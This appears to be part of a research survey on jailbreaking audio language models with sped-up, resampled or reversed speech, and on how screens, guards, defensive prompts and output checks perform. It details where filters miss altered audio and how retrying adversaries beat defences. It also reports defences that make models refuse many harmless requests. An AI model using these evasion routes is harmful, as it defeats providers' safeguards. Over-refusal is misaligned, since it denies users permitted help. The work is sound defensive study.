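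Cheng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 32 combinations of alterations for each of 262 explicit questions. GPT-4o-Audio's rate rose from 0.7% for the plain recording to 8.4% when success with any of the 32 combinations counted, and Qwen2-Audio's rose from 13.3% to 48.8%. If the 32 tries were independent and each had a 0.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 20% of the time, more than twice GPT-4o-Audio's 8.4%. In practice the tries aren't independent, because a model that firmly refuses one version of a question will probably refuse the others too. In JALMBench, with 600 altered recordings per request, GPT-4o-Audio's rate reached 65.4%.

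These totals still matter to a provider, because a determined user can keep trying. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting the effort alongside the rate. In their tests, preparing and running all 20 signal-altered recordings took about 58 seconds per request, compared with about three for a plain one. But a total over many tries depends on how many times the user tries as well as on the effect of the sound, so it isn't comparable with the result of a single try at a plain recording.

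### What a clean test would hold fixed

A test would isolate the effect of speed by taking one recording of each request and changing only its speed. Time-stretching, resampling, local reversal and whole reversal each need separate results.

In another of Feng and colleagues' experiments, a synthesiser spoke each request again with a different combination of speaking rate, language, accent, emotion, age and gender, and 45.8% of requests succeeded within 20 tries. Speaking rate may have contributed, but many of the recordings were translations, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of changing the rate while keeping the words the same.

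Tests of speed must also keep the voice the same. On average, JALMBench found almost no difference between a synthetic voice (22.1%) and recordings by six people (21.5%), which supports using synthetic speech in tests. Results for individual models varied more. A British accent raised Spirit LM's rate from 27.2% to 39.8% and lowered SALMONN's from 38.6% to 19.1%. If the faster recordings also had a different speaker, a difference of that size could easily hide the effect of speed.

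The normal and altered versions need the same number of tries. Sending the normal file 20 times isn't enough if the model always picks its most likely next word, as Feng and colleagues' models did, because it will give the same answer every time. A fairer comparison would use 20 new readings of the request at normal speed and 20 at the altered speed, all in the same voice.

Finally, the researchers need to know whether the model understood the speech. Asking it to transcribe a harmful request is a poor check, because it might refuse, or it might understand words that its transcript leaves out. A better check is to pair each harmful request with a harmless one of similar length and wording, record both in the same voice and alter them in the same way. If the model answers 90 of 100 harmless questions correctly at normal speed but only 50 at high speed, a fall in harmful answers at high speed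 is probably due to the model missing words. Such pairs are easy to produce. Peng and colleagues had a language model write a harmless version of each of their requests for their t-SNE maps. The harmless recordings would also show whether altered speech makes the model refuse more often.

With these checks, the researchers could sort the results by whether the model didn't understand the request, understood and refused, or understood and answered. If they also ran a transcript filter on the same recordings, they could measure how often the filter missed a request that the model answered.

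Tests need a large sample if harmful answers are rare. For a rise from 0.7% to 2.2%, as with GPT-4o-Audio, a test would need about 1,000 recordings at each speed to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Using the same requests at both speeds could reduce that number somewhat.

### Reversal, newer products and real incidents

None of these tests included local or whole reversal, and no published safety test of either appears to exist. The results for speed are a poor guide to the effects of reversal. A model might well answer some requests altered by short local reversals. Whole reversal would probably have a very low attack success rate against a model without tools, because the model couldn't follow the speech rather than because it refused. A system that can reverse the file itself would need a separate test with its tools switched on.

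There also seems to be no published test of how altered speed affects refusals in the commercial voice models of 2026. Feng and colleagues tested only open models and caution that commercial products may have further layers of protection. *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of audio language models, covers some later commercial models than the speed tests do. Its safety test uses spoken requests written to get round refusals, but the published results don't report any changes of speed separately. GPT-4o's audio versions refused 97.8% and 99.4% of the requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.9%. GPT-4o refused between 97.8% and 98.9% when it received only a speech recogniser's transcript, so the choice of sound or text made little difference for this model. *AHELM* suggests that OpenAI may have trained its models against these requests after earlier research used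 them successfully, in which case a new set might produce a lower refusal rate.

There appear to be no documented incidents of someone using reversed or speed-shifted speech to get a harmful answer from a commercial product. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because outsiders would learn of a successful request only if the user or the provider reported it.

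## Which screening methods help, and what do they cost?

Most checks on a recording work against only one kind of alteration, and running several blocks more harmless recordings as well as more harmful ones. A check on the model's answer works the same way however the recording was altered, but it can't undo anything the system has already done. Few published tests apply these methods to altered speech. In the broadest one, a standing instruction to the models cut harmful answers to altered recordings by about 90%, but the models then refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

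### Restoring a normal speaking rate

A screen can estimate the rate of speech and return it to normal before transcription. It can estimate the rate by counting syllables, for example, which appear as peaks of energy where the mouth opens for a vowel. The question about the last train has 11 syllables. Spoken over three seconds, that is 3.7 syllables a second, and at one and a half times the speed it is 5.5. Software set to a normal rate of 3.7 would stretch the fast version to about 1.5 times its length (5.5/3.7), so the recogniser would receive sounds of roughly the durations it was trained on.

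The right repair for sped-up speech depends on how it was sped up. If it was time-stretched, the software should lengthen the sounds without changing the pitch. If it was resampled, the software should play the recording more slowly, which also lowers the pitch and formants. High pitch and high formants suggest resampling, but a child who talks quickly has both. Trying both repairs avoids having to guess, but it doubles the amount of audio to transcribe.

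A perfect restoration would recover nearly all of the accuracy that Jin and colleagues' recognisers lost at 1.5 times speed. Real restorations recover less, because stretching smears the sound and resampling may have permanently removed the highest frequencies. The loss of those frequencies is probably tolerable, because even at double speed the remaining ones cover about the range of an ordinary telephone call, which recognisers handle well.

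Errors in estimating the speaking rate should do less harm if they make the speech too slow rather than too fast. Adolfi and colleagues found that transcription errors rose faster with compression than with stretching, so a screen that needlessly slows a fast talker will usually still produce a usable transcript. The transcript will contain some new errors, as Whisper's did for slowed sentences in Tuttösí and colleagues' test. Restoring the rate does not help with either kind of reversal.

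### Transcribing several versions

A screen can transcribe several copies of a recording and check each transcript, instead of estimating what happened to the recording. It might use six copies: the recording as it arrived, two slower versions, two faster ones and a reversed one. If any transcript contains a forbidden request, the screen flags the recording.

The reversed copy is the most valuable of the six because it turns a fully reversed recording back into ordinary speech. None of the copies undoes local reversal, but when the reversed segments are short, the unmodified copy often still gives a usable transcript.

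Checking more copies of each recording produces more false alarms, because a flag on any copy flags the recording. If checking one copy wrongly flags 1% of harmless recordings, and the errors are independent, checking six copies wrongly flags 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%. Out of 10,000 harmless recordings, the screen would flag about 590 instead of 100, and it would require six times the transcription.

The errors won't be fully independent. A news report about a robbery may trigger the filter in every copy with a readable transcript because the filter reacts to the subject, while a misheard word may cause a false alarm in only one copy. If the same harmless recordings triggered all six copies, the total false-alarm rate would stay at 1%. The table shows some cases in between, including one that reduces processing by making the five extra copies only for recordings that look odd.

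| Arrangement | Harmless recordings flagged, per 10,000 | Transcriptions per recording |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 100 | 1 |
| Six copies, independent errors | about 590 | 6 |
| Six copies, about half of each copy's errors shared | about 345 | 6 |
| Six copies, all errors shared | 100 | 6 |
| Extra copies for 5% of recordings, independent errors | about 125 | 1.25 |

Shared errors also limit what the extra copies catch. If each copy independently caught 60% of harmful sped-up requests, the six together would miss only 0.4% (0.4⁶). In practice, a mumbled name is likely to make most of them miss the same request. When a recording is wholly reversed, the other five copies catch almost nothing and still add false alarms.

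The 1% figure may also be too low for the reversed copy of an ordinary recording, because the copy is unintelligible and the recogniser may invent text for it. If one reversed copy in twenty produced invented text, and 19% of that text was alarming, as in Koenecke and colleagues' test, the filter would flag about 1% of harmless recordings because of their reversed copies, even if it made no mistakes of its own.

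*VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a delay of 250 to 320 milliseconds for transcribing audio with a small version of Whisper and then checking the text. Screening six copies one after another would take 1.5 to 1.9 seconds, a long pause in a spoken conversation. Screening them in parallel keeps the delay near a third of a second but needs about six times the hardware.

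A screen could also transcribe all six copies and check only the transcript the recogniser scores as most probable. That would keep the false alarm rate closer to 1%. But it relies on the recogniser giving low probabilities to its transcripts of nonsense audio, which is doubtful because it can produce fluent, made-up text from such audio.

### Disagreement and missing words

Comparing several transcripts of a recording is useful even if none contains a forbidden word. The screen can count the words on which two of them differ and treat a large difference as a sign that the transcripts are unreliable. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) suggest a similar check for software that identifies people by voice. They reason that processing a recording slightly should change the result less often for an ordinary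 voice than for a manipulated one, but they didn't measure how well this detects manipulation.

Disagreement between two transcripts shows that the speech is hard to transcribe, but not that it's harmful. If two transcripts of a harmless fast recording each have 20 errors per hundred words, they could differ on as many as 40. The check also misses errors that both transcripts share, such as when both copies of a recording are wrongly transcribed as "thanks for watching".

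A transcript can also be too short for the speech in the recording. At 150 words a minute, 15 seconds of speech should produce about 37 words. A transcript of three words is then suspicious, even if the words are harmless. The screen can calculate

coverage = words in the transcript / (2.5 × seconds of speech)

where 2.5 is the usual number of words per second. In this example coverage is 0.08.

A coverage cut-off high enough to catch some failed transcripts would also flag slow speakers. Gated Whisper, the dictation system that Mansoor and colleagues tested, left out about 39% of whispered words, so its coverage would be about 0.6 for someone speaking at the usual rate. Someone who speaks at half that rate has a coverage of about 0.5 even with a perfect transcript. Coverage is therefore best at finding nearly empty transcripts. It can't detect a wholly reversed recording whose transcript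 is nonsense of normal length.

Calculating coverage also requires measuring the seconds of speech. If a voice activity detector classifies a whisper as silence, the calculation omits those seconds and coverage looks normal. Counting every stretch that isn't quiet avoids this, but then music and traffic count as missing speech.

These warning signs are more useful for deciding which recordings to check further than for blocking them. Low coverage or large disagreement could trigger transcription of the extra copies, as in the last row of the table above. Harmful recordings without these signs would still be transcribed only once.

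### Guards that take the sound directly

VoiceSHIELD-Small, the guard that Ranjan and colleagues built, avoids relying on a transcript. It takes the outputs of a small Whisper model's encoder and averages them into a single list of numbers:

h = (1/T) · Σ eₜ

Here eₜ is the encoder's output at moment t, and T is the number of outputs. A small neural network converts h into a probability that the recording is malicious, and the guard blocks the recording if that probability is above a chosen threshold. Whisper's decoder can transcribe the recording at the same time, but the guard's decision doesn't depend on the transcript.

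The guard still can't recover information the encoder loses, and Ranjan and colleagues used OpenAI's encoder without retraining it. If the encoder merges three sounds of a sped-up word, the guard can't tell them apart either. Averaging also discards order, so the guard depends on the encoder having already related the words to one another, and reversing the whole recording disrupts that step.

The guard may be less reliable on short recordings. The software pads each recording to 30 seconds, which gives 1,500 outputs, and a two-second phrase fills only 100 of them. If the average includes the padding, the phrase has little influence on it. Two of the seven harmful clips that the guard missed were under two seconds. The software also cuts off anything beyond 30 seconds, so an operator has to split longer recordings and check every part. Slowing speech makes a recording longer and so more likely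 to exceed the limit.

On 947 test clips, the guard missed 7 of 300 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 harmless ones. Four of the missed clips had heavy background noise. Classification took 45 to 60 milliseconds on a fast graphics card and 90 to 120 on a cheaper one. Lowering the threshold should catch more harmful clips but cause more false alarms. In the tests, a low setting raised the false alarm rate from 0.15% to 0.45%.

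This is a good result on an easy test. Voice actors recorded all the clips in English in a studio, and the harmless ones included requests to set a timer or tell a joke. Nearly a third of the clips were harmful, a far higher share than most products would receive. If 10 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, a guard with the same error rates would catch nearly all 10 and wrongly flag about 15, so most of its flags would be wrong. The test didn't include sped-up or reversed speech.

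*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) divides screening between two guards. One checks the waveform for sounds that a transcript leaves out, such as gunfire, screams, a child's voice or a public figure's voice. The other judges what the speaker says, but it does so by transcribing the recording with Whisper large-v3 and passing the text to a language model. A set of rules then combines the results to allow the recording, block it or send it for review.

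AudioGuard got 87.1% of judgements right on average across seven sets of recordings, compared with 74.0% for Google's Gemini 3 in the same role. It took 1.4 seconds per recording on a local machine, while Gemini 3 took 3.2 seconds over the internet. On sets with both spoken words and other sounds to detect, a judgement counted as right only if both labels were correct. Most of AudioGuard's advantage came from the sounds and voices. When Kang and colleagues scored only how the words were judged on their main set of speech recordings, AudioGuard got 93.6% and Gemini 3 got 93.4%.

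Those percentages may be unreliable. On one set, AudioGuard reportedly got both labels right for 91.3% of recordings but the label for the words right for only 86.2%, which is impossible if both figures were scored the same way.

AudioGuard still relies mainly on a transcript to screen altered speech. If Whisper misses the words, the text guard can't check them, and the sound guard has no category for missing words or reversed speech. Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard on Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, which includes speed changes, but didn't report results by type of alteration.

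Their training method may be worth copying. They had a synthesiser read texts aloud, transcribed the speech and trained the text guard on the imperfect transcripts, which raised its accuracy on the main speech set from 90.2% to 93.6%. An operator could also change the speed of the synthetic speech before transcribing it, so that the guard is trained on the errors that fast speech causes. This would help with misspelt and misheard words, but no training can enable a text guard to screen words that are missing from the transcript.

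In *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that a guard that processes speech, other sounds and text together lowered attack success to 20% on their own benchmark of mixed recordings. The benchmark doesn't test speed-shifted or reversed speech.

### A guard and a prompt on ten models

Feng and colleagues tried two defences in their test of ten open audio language models. One was VoiceSHIELD, which they spell VoiceShield, placed in front of each model. The other was a defensive prompt, a standing written instruction to watch for harmful requests.

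| | No defence | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, plain recording | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Harmful requests answered, any of 20 recordings with signal changes | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless requests refused, plain recording | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield lowered the success rate of attacks using altered recordings by only about 15% in relative terms, and it blocked about 16% of the harmless requests that the models had previously answered. Blocking one request in six at random, with the same decision for every copy of a request, would have worked about as well.

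VoiceShield wrongly flagged 0.15% of harmless clips in its own test, but the rise in refusals here means that it blocked at least 13.6% of harmless requests. This is probably because it was trained on a narrower idea of harm. Its malicious examples were mostly attempts to manipulate a voice system, such as asking for a password or telling the model to ignore its instructions. It cut the success rate of harmful requests phrased in that way from 17.6% to 0.4%, but plain questions about crimes and harmless questions on related subjects differ from those examples.

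VoiceShield barely reduced the attack success rate, from 45.8% to 44.1%, when the 20 recordings differed in speaking rate, accent, emotion and language instead of signal processing. Many of those recordings weren't in English, the only language in VoiceShield's training data.

The defensive prompt did much better, probably because it acts inside the model and so applies to whatever the model has understood. Some of the improvement came from the models refusing more requests of every kind, including about 35% of the harmless ones they had previously answered. But the prompt also stopped 90% of the attacks that had succeeded with altered recordings, so the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones to a useful degree.

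Out of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the prompt prevented 201 harmful answers to altered recordings and caused 290 more refusals of harmless requests in plain recordings. VoiceShield prevented 34 and caused 136. Real products receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so in practice both methods would cause many more unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer they prevent.

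Neither defence slowed responses much. VoiceShield added 0.14 seconds per request, but it cut the average wait from 2.8 seconds to 2.0 for requests that every system refused, because a blocked request never reaches the model. The prompt also saved time by making answers shorter.

As in the undefended test, the results don't isolate the effect of speed. Feng and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests only on unaltered synthetic speech, so it's unknown how often either defence would refuse harmless requests that were sped up.

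### Processing the sound to break an attack

A provider can also process every recording before the model receives it, to try to disrupt any alteration without spoiling ordinary speech. Chen and colleagues tested 22 such transformations, including compression, smoothing and added noise, on software that identifies speakers by their voices. Most of the study concerns other kinds of manipulation, but one experiment reversed very short segments of speech in place and another sped speech up. In both, an attack succeeded if the software still recognised the speaker, even though people would hear mostly noise.

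Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 96% of the time. The table gives the range across all 22 transformations and the results for four of them. In each pair, the second figure is for an adversary who adapts by trying recordings on the defended system until one works.

| Transformation | Ordinary voices recognised | Local reversal succeeds | Accelerated speech succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
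| None | 99.8% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| Range across all 22 | 83.9–99.8% | 23.3–89.9% → 53.8–96.5% | 43.3–90.7% → 67.4–96.4% |
| MP3 compression, constant rate | 96.4% | 23.3% → 68.0% | 56.3% → 88.4% |
| Rounding the measurements | 86.8% | 49.2% → 77.7% | 43.3% → 73.9% |
| Merging similar slices | 94.0% | 43.3% → 53.8% | 57.1% → 67.4% |
| AAC compression, variable rate | 99.8% | 89.9% → 96.5% | 90.3% → 95.2% |

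MP3 compression seemed to work very well against local reversal, but not after the adversary adapted to it. Chen and colleagues' own method, which merges similar slices, held up best, perhaps because it includes a random step that makes the result harder to predict. Variable-rate AAC compression did not affect ordinary voices, but it barely affected the attacks either.

These figures may not carry over to audio language models. The software had to recognise voices, and a voice can remain recognisable after changes that make the words unintelligible, as Elbanna's experiment with whole reversal showed. It was also an older statistical system choosing among ten known speakers. A modern speech encoder trains on huge amounts of compressed internet audio, so MP3 compression would probably affect it much less.

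Chen and colleagues also had a different purpose, which was to stop the software from recognising manipulated recordings. A provider could want the same for its model, but a filter has to recognise the words to judge them. If the provider degraded only the filter's copy of the audio, the filter would miss even more of what the model can understand.

The effect of an adapting adversary is more likely to be general. A provider's screen will do better in a test on a fixed collection of altered recordings than against someone who can keep trying, and this is just as true of a screen that checks six copies.

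### Giving the filter and the model the same audio

Some of the gap comes from software that processes the filter's copy of a recording but not the model's. A provider can remove that part of the gap by processing the recording once and sending the same file to both. The model then doesn't receive a whispered sentence that a voice activity detector has discarded, and both get the corrected version if the software corrects the speaking rate.

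The filter and the model can still recover different words because their encoders and training differ. Sending the model only the filter's transcript would remove most of the remaining mismatch, but the model would lose the speaker's tone and any noise the user is asking about.

The shared processing has to be good because its mistakes now affect both the product and the screen. A detector that loses many whispered words would make the assistant useless to someone whispering near a sleeping baby. The rounding in Chen and colleagues' test lowered accuracy on ordinary voices by 13 points.

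The system's tools also need the same version of the recording. If the model receives a processed recording but can open the original file with an audio tool, it can again receive audio that differs from what was screened.

### Checking restored audio, tool results and answers

When a system can reverse a recording itself, the input screen may run too early. The provider can run the screen again whenever a tool produces new audio or text. In the earlier example of the reversed train question, a filter on tool results would receive a transcript of ordinary speech and should work about as well as it does on any normal recording.

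This check adds little overhead because it runs only when the system uses a tool. It also works for other repairs, such as slowing a recording down. It can't help when the model recovers the words from the altered sound without a tool, because there is no new transcript to check.

An output check covers that case because it examines the model's answer, which is in clear language even if the request wasn't. Peng and colleagues filtered answers instead of requests for this reason.

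An output check adds a factor to the earlier formula for attack success. The share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer becomes roughly

gap × a × (1 − o)

where a is again the share of understood requests that the model answers, and o is the share of harmful answers that the output check catches. Take the gap of 0.94 from the earlier example of a system that reverses the file first. If the model answers 10% of the harmful requests, 9.4% end in a harmful answer without an output check. A check that catches 90% of harmful answers reduces this to 0.9%. The real figure could be higher, because an unusual answer might get past both the model's safety training and the check.

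Output checks delay the answer. Feng and colleagues used a language model to score answers afterward, which took about a second for each request that all ten models answered. A similar check would add about the same delay if it waited for the whole answer. Voice products can check the answer in pieces as the model produces it, but then the user may hear the start of an answer before the check stops it.

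Some answers are harmful only in context. "Yes, that would work" is harmless unless the question was about a crime, so the check needs the best available transcript of the request as well as the answer. If the system can send messages or move money, the harm may come from an action instead of the answer, so the provider has to check each action before the system carries it out.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

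A screen with a low average false-alarm rate can still wrongly flag a few people often. Suppose a screen wrongly flags 10% of requests from the 5% of users who speak in a certain way, but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The average is about 1%, but someone in the small group who makes 20 requests a day would have an average of two refused daily.

There is little evidence about which people false alarms affect. Ranjan and colleagues' guard flagged only one harmless clip, which had a speaker with a non-native accent and a second person talking at the same time. One clip can't establish a pattern, and they didn't record which accents were in their training data. Kang and colleagues' text guard scored 0.86 in English on a measure that combines misses and false alarms (1 would be perfect), and between 0.56 and 0.69 in 16 other languages. They don't say how much of that difference came from false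 alarms. None of the three studies that tested these guards reports false alarms separately for fast or slow speakers, sped-up playback or music.

Screening may wrongly flag people who speak very slowly or very fast. Slow speakers produce few words per second, so a check for short transcripts may flag them even if the transcript is perfect. That could include people recovering from a stroke and people speaking a language they are still learning. Koenecke and colleagues also found slightly more invented text for speakers with aphasia, which would add to disagreement between transcripts. Very fast talkers' transcripts have more errors, and a rule against sped-up recordings could flag their natural speech as altered.

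Playing a podcast at double speed doesn't usually change the file, so most people who do this would never trigger a screen. They could trigger one if a microphone picks up the fast playback, for example when they ask an assistant about a lecture that is still running, or if they upload a sped-up copy. If the player used resampling, an adult's pitch and formants would also be closer to a child's. A guard such as AudioGuard, which checks for children's voices, might then apply the wrong rules, although Kang and colleagues didn't test this.

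Musicians and sound designers have ordinary reasons to send reversed speech to a model. They might want to know what the words in a backwards vocal are, how to recreate an effect or whether a sample is clean enough to use. Singing also stretches words over long notes, so it has few words per second.

A screen disrupts these users much less if it checks altered audio further instead of blocking it. Suppose 1,000 recordings contain harmless reversed speech and 10 contain harmful reversed speech. A rule that blocks all reversed speech would stop all 1,000 harmless recordings along with the 10 harmful ones. A screen that restored each recording to its normal direction and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless transcripts would stop about 10 harmless recordings. If the restored version is still unclear, the product can ask the user to repeat or type the request, which takes a few seconds.
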